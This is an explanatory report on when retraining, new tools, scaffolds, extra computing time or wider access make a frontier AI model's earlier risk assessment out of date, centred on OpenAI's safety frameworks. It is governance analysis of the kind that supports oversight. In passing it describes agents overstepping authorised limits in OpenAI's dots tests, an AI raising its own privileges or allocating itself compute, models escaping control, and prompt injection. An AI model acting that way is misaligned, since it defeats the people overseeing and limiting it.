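# When changes to an assessed AI model call for a new risk assessment

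## What gets assessed, and what can change afterwards

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. The model seldom stays the same after testing. In the following months, its developer may retrain it, connect it to new tools, build other products on it or open it to more people. After each of these changes, someone has to decide whether the first assessment is still valid.

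For example, a company might test a model as a chatbot. Testers ask it about pathogens and software flaws, experts grade the answers, and the company concludes that the model would be of little help to an attacker. Six months later, the company connects it to a web browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands that a computer runs). The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its responses, have not changed. But the model can now look up information, run the programs it writes, read the error messages and try again. It also reads web pages written by strangers, some of which may contain hidden instructions that divert it from the user's task, an attack called prompt injection.

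The old test still partly counts. The company still knows roughly what the model can recall and explain, but very little about what it can do with a search engine and a computer, or how it behaves when a web page contains hostile instructions. OpenAI faced a similar question in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a relative of its o3 model that came with both tools. For comparison, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes scores for o3 on factual questions that are better than those OpenAI first published, because the earlier scores came from o3 without a browser.

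### Safety frameworks and the two halves of an assessment

A developer's rules for such decisions, if it has any, are usually in its safety framework, a published document on how it assesses its most capable models for severe risks and limits those risks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with a published framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks have different titles (such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Risk Management Framework) but much the same parts. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. A typical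 threshold is enough skill in biology to help a novice make a known pathogen. Nine cover when or how often the developer will run its tests. Only seven cover elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. This gap matters when a model is later changed, because a new tool can easily bring out abilities that testers missed by not trying hard enough.

A risk assessment covers a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Testers estimate how much the model could do, at most, to help someone cause severe harm or to cause it on its own initiative. They also examine whether refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring and limits on access are sufficient for a model that capable. The two parts may need different test conditions. For an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an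 upper bound, and measured safety behaviour at the lowest available setting because the vast majority of use happens there.

A later change can affect the assessment of the model's capabilities, the case for releasing it, or both. If a developer loosens a filter, the model's knowledge of chemistry stays the same, but the case for release is weaker. Giving the model a browser may well affect both.

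Readers may struggle to find out from a company's safety framework whether a particular change to a model calls for a new risk assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will decide or check afterwards whether it kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54% in the review, three times the median.

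### Model, system, product, deployment

Part of the vagueness comes from four words that people use loosely. OpenAI's dots, always-on assistants launched in September 2026, are a convenient example because the appendix on them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes between the four.

The model is GPT-6 Astra, a set of weights that OpenAI released on September 3. The system consists of Astra, a scaffold, a cloud computer and browser for each dot, connections to email and other apps, a time budget, and a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The scaffold, which OpenAI calls a harness, is software that lets a model plan, call tools and act over many steps. Astra also runs in the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so one model belongs to two systems. The product is dots, the named service that customers subscribe to. A deployment is the release of a product or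 model to particular people on particular terms. OpenAI deployed dots on September 29, at first only to subscribers on its Pro plan.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index (a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT), the models available in that product vary, and older ones drop out. The entry lists GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5, and GPT-4o. A customer who reads the July 2025 system card and then opens the product may therefore be using a model that the card does not cover.

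### "Models or systems": the Seoul commitments

Developers largely decide for themselves which of the four they must assess. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. Sixteen companies signed at the time and, by METR's count, four more have joined since. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework and to assess the risks of their "frontier models or systems" before any deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. The text, available in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), pairs models with systems throughout, even in its definition of frontier AI. The UK government's discussion paper for its own summit in 2023 had defined frontier AI as models only.

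The wider wording also covers systems, but the "or" means a signatory can choose whether to assess the model or the system. A company that chooses the model can test Astra once and treat dots as another use of a model it has already assessed. If it chooses the system instead, it has a new one to assess whenever the harness changes.

One passage supports the stricter reading. It says that risk assessments should consider a model's capabilities, "the context in which they are developed and deployed", and how well the safeguards work. Giving a model a browser and a terminal surely changes that context. But the commitments don't specify how large a change must be to require a new assessment. They also cover only AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so a smaller version of an assessed model could fall out of scope while keeping some of the abilities that made the original worrying.

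### Four kinds of change

Some changes alter the model's weights, including updates and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, produces a new set of weights. The amount of extra training is a poor guide to its effect. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published by the London organisation Apollo Research in November 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues cite a method that drastically improved a language model's performance using between 0.1% and 1% of the computation of its original training. They conclude that the level of scrutiny should depend on the ability that a round of training may add, however short the round.

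Other changes leave the weights alone and alter the model's tools, scaffolds, permissions, or the computing time it may spend on a question. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that runs more computation in parallel while it works on an answer.

Developers also add new inputs and outputs, such as voice, images and video. These changes can fall into either of the first two groups, because a developer may have to retrain a model to process sound or images, or may only attach a separate speech program to it. In both cases, the safeguards have to handle material they weren't designed for. OpenAI introduced a test for this with ChatGPT agent, using disallowed requests that combine text with a picture.

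The last kind of change is in who has access. A model that can explain how to build a biological weapon poses a greater risk when anyone can download it than when only a few vetted researchers can use it, though the model hasn't changed.

Real announcements tend to combine different kinds of change. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI gave a much larger public access to dots by opening them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and extending them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, as its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that new tools and permissions arrived at the same time. Dots could now sign in to websites through a password manager, and Plus users in the United States gained a feature for making purchases with their approval. Ortiz had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why only Pro subscribers had dots in September.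 Altman cited the computing cost and the chance to learn how people use them, so a staged release is not always evidence of caution about severe risks.

### Affordances

Sharkey and colleagues use the concept of affordances to explain why a browser matters so much even when the weights are the same. They define affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available, such as internet access. They then distinguish a system's absolute capabilities, which are everything it could do given any affordances, from its contextual capabilities, which are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. If a model knows how to browse but has no connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual capabilities. Giving it a browser greatly expands its contextual capabilities without adding to its absolute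 ones.

A further category, reachable capabilities, may be the most important for agents. These include whatever a system could do after using its present affordances to obtain more. The paper gives the harmless example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can use a browser to find and use an online calculator. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a more worrying example, in which an AI system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

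"Affordance" does not have a settled meaning. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a 2025 paper on governing AI agents, applies the term to a system's components and design, classes code execution as a capability, and traces the term to work by Gaver in 1991. Changing a model's surroundings can also change its abilities, not only its affordances. Sharkey and colleagues note that language models learn from the text they are given. If a developer puts the manual for a hacking tool into the system prompt of a model that lacks hacking skills, the system may acquire them without any change to its weights. They treat this as a change in absolute capabilities and recommend a new audit.

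Whether the first test still covers the chatbot with its new browser depends on how the company ran it. If the testers gave the model a browser, a terminal and a good scaffold, even though the product had none of these at launch, their result may cover the new product quite well, at least for capabilities. If they only typed questions into a chat window, they measured the contextual capabilities of a chatbot and learned little about what the model could do with tools. Even a test with all these tools can prove that the model has an ability but not that it lacks one. OpenAI warned in the ChatGPT agent card that its results were a lower bound, since longer runs or other scaffolds might bring out more.

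Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit for every proposed change in affordances, including wider distribution and altered guardrails. Read literally, this would require an audit for each plugin and each new group of users. They acknowledge that they put safety ahead of cost and political viability. A company that ships changes every week will want a lighter review for most of them.

### Three possible answers

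When a model changes, its developer can rely on the old assessment, run a partial check, or do a new full assessment. Relying on the old assessment means using carried-over results, which are findings about one model or version used to support a claim about another without a new test. In a partial check, the developer repeats or designs only the tests whose results the change might affect.

A single launch can involve more than one of these. For dots, OpenAI carried over the capability half of the assessment. It treats them as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity (the lower and upper of its two threshold levels) because Astra powers them. This matters little in cybersecurity, where there is no higher level to reach. But in biology dots could still reach Critical, and the appendix contains no new test of whether constant operation and a team of subagents bring Astra any closer to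 that level.

OpenAI did run new tests on the safeguards and on the model's behaviour in its new setting. The safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in the dots harness and 85% in the baseline configuration, so they seem to work about as well in the new setting. Another test gave a dot a chain of related tasks with shifting limits on what it was authorised to do. OpenAI flagged moderate oversteps in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. It found no severe breaches. The result is a good argument for partial checks, because a test made up of separate tasks could not have revealed the increase.

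A partial check depends on someone judging beforehand what the change could affect. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that Pro's extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Sometimes a test that takes less work can show whether a more laborious one is needed. GPT-6 Luna, another model in Astra's family, scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level in biology, so OpenAI skipped the separate tests for the Critical level.

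A full reassessment takes a lot of work, and it can change a model's classification. Fortune (2025) reported that after a new round of capability tests, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

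## How much tools, scaffolding and computing time change a model's abilities

A developer can make an old capability test badly out of date without changing the model's weights. In published comparisons, changing the scaffold has almost doubled the same model's score. With a larger computing budget, models have completed a simulated network attack that none of them had finished with a smaller one. Other comparisons, however, showed almost no difference.

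### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including tools, prompting, scaffolds and methods for choosing among several answers. The original researchers had used different benchmarks, so their results weren't comparable. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each result into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C scores as well with a tool as a model trained with C′ scores without it, the gain is C′/C.

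Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of maths, facts and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Teaching it to use them took about 0.1% of the computation used in its original training.

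That teaching did change Toolformer's weights. The review also covers LATS, an agent scaffold that needs no extra training. Its gain was more than 10 on a programming benchmark, though producing an answer cost about 80 times as much. Most of the gains in the review were above 5.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 also doesn't make a model as good all round as one trained with 20 times the computation, because a tool such as a calculator helps only with certain tasks, while extra training tends to help with nearly everything.

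Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later applied the measure to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It reported in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on a set of PhD-level science questions. For a similar pair of Claude models, the central estimate was around 10, within a range from 1 to 100. Extra training and longer thinking contributed about equally to that gain. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

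The measure shows that cheap changes can greatly affect a model's abilities. But the same model's scores before and after a change would be more useful for deciding whether a particular launch needs a new assessment.

### One model, several scaffolds

Many such comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes from open-source Python projects. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of them in a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold reached 62.2%. The best scaffolds typically gave a model more tools or computing time, and prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating a bug and for writing test cases. An attacker could tailor a scaffold to a specific goal in much the same way.

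A model sometimes scores low only because it can't use the tools it was given. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a score of 33% on that benchmark for DeepSeek's R1-0528, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models often failed the task because they didn't call the tools at all.

In a more recent case, staff at HAL, a Princeton leaderboard for AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of published papers. The model scored 42% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 33% in a general-purpose one, according to the leaderboard's entry for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 78% in Anthropic's own coding agent, according to the entry for *Claude Code*. Greater spending does not explain the difference, since the Claude Code run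 cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run $169. After correcting a few grading errors by hand, the staff declared *CORE-Bench Hard* solved.

METR compared the same model in the same product with its own scaffold and found nothing of the kind. It measures time horizons: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the best. When METR redrew its results at random many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as a coin lands heads. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant,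 and giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit for its computing budget.)

Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score compared with CORE-Agent but did not improve it compared with METR's simple loop. The two comparisons used different tasks, but a likely reason is that METR's loop already suited the model and CORE-Agent did not. Scores also depend on how well the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

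Performance differences between competent coding scaffolds tend to be small. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points for the same model, most of them within the margin of error, although the number of tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks. Each model worked in Claude Code, in its own developer's scaffold and in an open-source one, and its best score out of three runs varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median on a set of hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the test with nothing changed.

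Better models don't always depend less on their scaffolds. On SWE-bench, the gap between scaffolds does seem to have narrowed. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8% and a far richer one 77.6%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores did vary by only 4 to 6 points, but the gap for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions was 28 points, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures.

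Starace's ReAct scaffold had a web browser, whereas the other two had web search and a text editor, so the tools may account for part of that gap. This makes his study a weaker test of scaffolds alone but more like a real launch, in which tools and scaffold usually change together. The effect of changing scaffolds is hard to predict from a model's general strength. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows in several languages, GLM-5.1's results varied by less than one percentage point across four scaffolds, while the largest spread for any model was 22.5 points.

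There is less evidence on the effect of tools alone. The runs in *What Does a Harness Buy?* were all offline, so they can't show what a browser would add. More tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case at the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. A poor score in a product with many tools is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless.

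### More computing time per task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how models perform when they are allowed to work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and ran each task five times in each of two conditions. They let the models use far more tokens than usual, summarise earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual range.

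| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks in a computer terminal | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
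| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends partly on feedback that a real user might not have. It was 15.5 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

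Scores on the two software benchmarks look insensitive to computing time mainly because testers already allow a lot of it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. For a new product, the relevant quantity is therefore the difference between the budget in the old test and the budget customers will have. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the small budget that testers usually allow, perhaps because a model answering a medical question has no way to check its work. If advice on biology behaves similarly, extra computing time will matter less there than in cybersecurity, but one medical benchmark is not enough evidence to assume so.

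The cybersecurity results are the most worrying. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the later work, AISI estimated the length of hacking task, in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

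An attacker could afford a larger token budget. A run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a budget that was more than enough a year ago may now be too small.

### Testing in advance or testing again

A developer can test a model at the outset with the best tools available and a lot of computing time, so that the result also covers later products. Or it can test the product it is about to launch, then test again when it adds tools or computing time.

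OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leans towards testing in advance. It aims to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, using the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Google DeepMind's framework also mentions testing for likely future systems. A thorough first test can make many later ones unnecessary, and it also covers changes the developer will never hear about. As Davidson and colleagues point out, improving a finished model is cheap enough for many outsiders to do. A company can hardly schedule a new assessment for a scaffold that a customer builds in private.

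Testers may use both methods. After assessing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and escaping control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether that conclusion still applied. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and found no changes to the model's affordances that were critical to those risks. The earlier finding reduced the work needed, but METR could rely on it only after confirming that its conditions still held.

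Testing in advance fails most clearly when the important tool doesn't exist yet. The phrase "presently-available" ties a result to the date of the test. One of OpenAI's descriptions of Critical capability in biology is a model that can be connected to equipment and carry out the full production of a biological threat without human intervention. Whether a model fits that description depends partly on what laboratory equipment is available, so even good testers can't settle the question before such equipment exists.

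Weak elicitation is harder to spot from outside. The CORE-Agent score for Opus 4.5 looked like an ordinary result until someone tried Claude Code. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends using leading products like Claude Code to find out the most a model can do, and a standard scaffold to compare models. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its own scaffold, test environments and token limits and re-ran key models, whose scores improved significantly, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Elicitation effort can also vary within a single set of tests. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main time-horizon study and did less for the rest.

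The effect of computing time is easier to see, provided that the developer publishes scores at several budgets. If scores stop rising at the larger budgets, a product that lets the model work even longer probably won't improve its results much, at least with the same tools. If scores were still rising when the test ended, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a capability threshold.

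OpenAI's warning about the ChatGPT agent results follows from its general policy. The Preparedness Framework describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, and commits OpenAI to watching for new techniques and reassessing the evaluations as needed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, repeats the point and adds safety margins, such as stricter treatment for models that might have crossed a threshold. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a similar "safety buffer", with protections starting below the level of ability thought to be dangerous. But a margin has to be large enough to cover later improvements, and measured gains from a new scaffold alone range from none to a near doubling of performance.

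By testing again, a developer can avoid guessing at that margin, at least for its own products. Automated tests need not be expensive, though studies with human experts or laboratory work cost far more. Since a rerun with nothing changed can alter the outcome of 13% of tasks, the developer should run the old and new configurations several times each on the same tasks before deciding whether a difference is real. It should also give the model at least as much computing time as the product will allow. Otherwise the new test, like the old one, could underestimate the model's abilities.

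## When OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, is still the company's main text on when to assess a changed model. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December. Section 3.2 covers scope in a general rule, four examples and a footnote.

Under the general rule, the framework covers a deployment, whether new or changed, if there is a "plausible chance" that it will meet one of the capability thresholds, unless a Safeguards Report already deals with the risks at that level. This internal document lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and estimates how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

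A deployment within the framework's scope first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that gets that score may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A new assessment can therefore consist of automated tests alone or also include a long investigation.

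Because the rule applies to deployments, the same model can need a new assessment with each new product. The word "deployment" is only limited evidence for this reading, though, because OpenAI also writes of covered "models" and covered "systems" without explaining the difference.

A "plausible chance" is a low standard, and OpenAI's newer models easily meet it. In April 2025, the company believed that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. By December, it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg. Whether a new model needs a new assessment therefore usually depends on the second condition, which is whether OpenAI already has a report that covers the risk.

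### The four examples

OpenAI's first example is every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3. It sets no other condition, so a new flagship model needs testing even if nobody expects it to cross a threshold. But OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model", so people could disagree about whether smaller and cheaper models count.

The next example is any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. New tools and a new scaffold could meet this description without any change to the weights. However, the increase is measured against the frontier, not the model's own baseline version. If OpenAI gave a two-year-old model a browser and a terminal, the resulting agent might be far more capable than the old chatbot but still well behind the best agents on the market. In that case,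 it would fall outside this example even if its original assessment was badly out of date.

The example about deployment conditions fits that case better. It covers a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, if the change makes either of the two reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI mentions enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding "significant new features".

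The two reports can go out of date separately. A Capabilities Report based on tests with good tools and scaffolds may well still hold after the model is given a browser. The Safeguards Report is more likely to be out of date, because a browser exposes the model to prompt injection. Fine-tuning the model or releasing its weights could make both reports out of date. OpenAI's testers match their efforts to the access users will have, and would fine-tune a model themselves if the company planned to release its weights. A test designed for users who can only type prompts probably underestimates what someone with the weights could do.

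Opening a product to more people may also count as a changed condition, depending on why OpenAI thought the product was safe. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that misuse is under control: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches those who get past the refusals, or the people with access are trustworthy. A Safeguards Report that relies on a small group of vetted users no longer holds once every subscriber can use the product, though one that relies on refusals and monitoring might. Outsiders can't easily check whether a report still holds, because OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards for models at High, but not the reports themselves.

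The last of the four examples covers incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and it is the hardest to apply.

### Footnote 6 and models already at High

According to footnote 6, a model that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". Quantizing means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model takes fewer computing resources to run. The exemption doesn't apply if there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

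This is sensible when the original model is far below the threshold but riskier when it is just below, because a short round of training can add a lot of ability. The footnote is also ambiguous. Its place in a section on testing suggests an exemption from testing, but "safety measures" could refer only to safeguards.

The footnote doesn't mention derivatives of models at High. This hardly mattered in April 2025, because OpenAI had not yet classed any model or product as High, and the exemption covered practically everything it might derive. ChatGPT agent reached High in biology that July. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The exemption now applies mainly to derivatives of older or weaker models, although its wording hasn't changed.

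Derivatives of stronger models fall under the general rule, which, read literally, can leave them out of scope. For example, OpenAI already has a Safeguards Report for High in biology, so a new agent built on a model at that level would be out of scope if it had no plausible chance of reaching Critical in biology or a new threshold in another area. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, because once a report covers Critical, nothing built on Astra has a higher threshold to reach.

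An argument for this reading is that it spares OpenAI from proving the same thing repeatedly. OpenAI points out that many safeguards can be reused and expects most deployments to need few new ones. But a Safeguards Report is supposed to describe how harm could happen in a given deployment, and a report about a chatbot can hardly cover the risks of an agent that reads email from strangers. The stricter reading seems better because it gives the example about deployment conditions a purpose. It is also closer to what OpenAI did with dots, when it retested Astra's safeguards in the new harness.

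OpenAI has to measure an update's gain to know whether it is unexpectedly significant, and therefore whether the update is within the framework's scope. But the framework requires Scalable Evaluations only for models that are already within its scope. OpenAI can avoid this circularity by running a few quick tests on every update or by checking the general benchmark scores that its product teams already collect, but Section 3.2 doesn't require it to do either.

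The word "unexpectedly" is also a problem. If OpenAI trained an update to be better at finding software flaws and succeeded, the gain would be significant but not unexpected. The update would have to fall within the scope for another reason, perhaps because it is a frontier model. Outsiders would find the test almost impossible to apply without knowing what OpenAI had forecast.

The framework has one more trigger, outside section 3.2. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. A widely shared jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) could lead OpenAI to reopen the safeguards half of an assessment even if neither the model nor the product had changed.

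### The triggers of December 2023

The first version of the framework had a simpler rule for updates. OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations "continually" before, during and after training, often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change". This included running them whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) more than doubled. The testing team also had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board.

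The 2023 rule was stricter about updates. It required a test after any real change in ability, whether or not OpenAI expected the change and whether or not a threshold was near. Under version 2, someone first has to judge that the change might matter. Version 2 is clearer about products. The 2023 triggers don't mention agents, new features or released weights, and it isn't obvious that a better scaffold would have counted towards the doubling of effective compute. If it had, the rule would have applied very often, because Davidson and colleagues estimated that most such improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

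In version 2, OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before and release them more often, so it needs tests that can keep up. That would be a fair reason to drop the doubling rule, which was based on training computation, but the rule's removal isn't among the twelve key changes listed in the change log at the end of the document.

Version 2 also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would deal with it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. Making a model more persuasive, as a lifelike voice might, is therefore no longer a reason for an assessment under the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. This limitation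 matters for new products, whose problems may not fit an existing category.

### Who decides doubtful cases

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The group only makes recommendations about whether to release a model. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the release decision and can do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions.

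OpenAI says it will record the group's decisions and reasoning internally, and employees can request a summary. It promises to publish results for "major deployments". If the group decides that a product is outside the scope, the public may never learn that the group considered it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, reviewed version 2 soon after it appeared, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He approved of its wide testing scope, including the coverage of agents that OpenAI uses only internally. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards are sufficient. He also expected OpenAI to do whatever its leaders wanted, and doubted that the advisory group or the board would object successfully. As evidence, he said OpenAI had ignored its promises in the 2023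 version to test models fine-tuned for misuse and to have independent parties audit its results.

Stein-Perlman also objects that a lower bound is not enough, since the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. Like Davidson and colleagues, he recommends a safety buffer. The margins in OpenAI's second framework partly meet this recommendation, though OpenAI doesn't specify their size.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

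That second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, describes how OpenAI complies with California's AI transparency law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document supplements that framework.

The answer for a given change can differ between the two. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also brings back manipulation, under the heading of influence operations and election interference, so a lifelike voice could matter under the newer document but not under the Preparedness Framework.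 However, OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand.

Section 4 contains the trigger for a new assessment of models that are subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI will act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis on which it accepted a model's risks. It will then complete a risk assessment and update the Model Report, which records the results, as appropriate. It gives three examples:

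- further post-training, meaning training after a model's initial, general training, that materially changes its capabilities
- uses of the model, or integrations into OpenAI's own systems, that materially increase risk
- a serious incident.

This trigger suits a new agent product better than section 3.2 does. It depends on whether OpenAI's original reasons for accepting the risk still hold now that the model can, for example, send email on its own. It can therefore apply even if the agent isn't approaching a new threshold and safeguards are already in place. Its weakness is that OpenAI never defines "materially", which it uses in the main rule and in two of its three examples. OpenAI also has to act only if it has reasonable grounds, which it may not have if it doesn't look for evidence.

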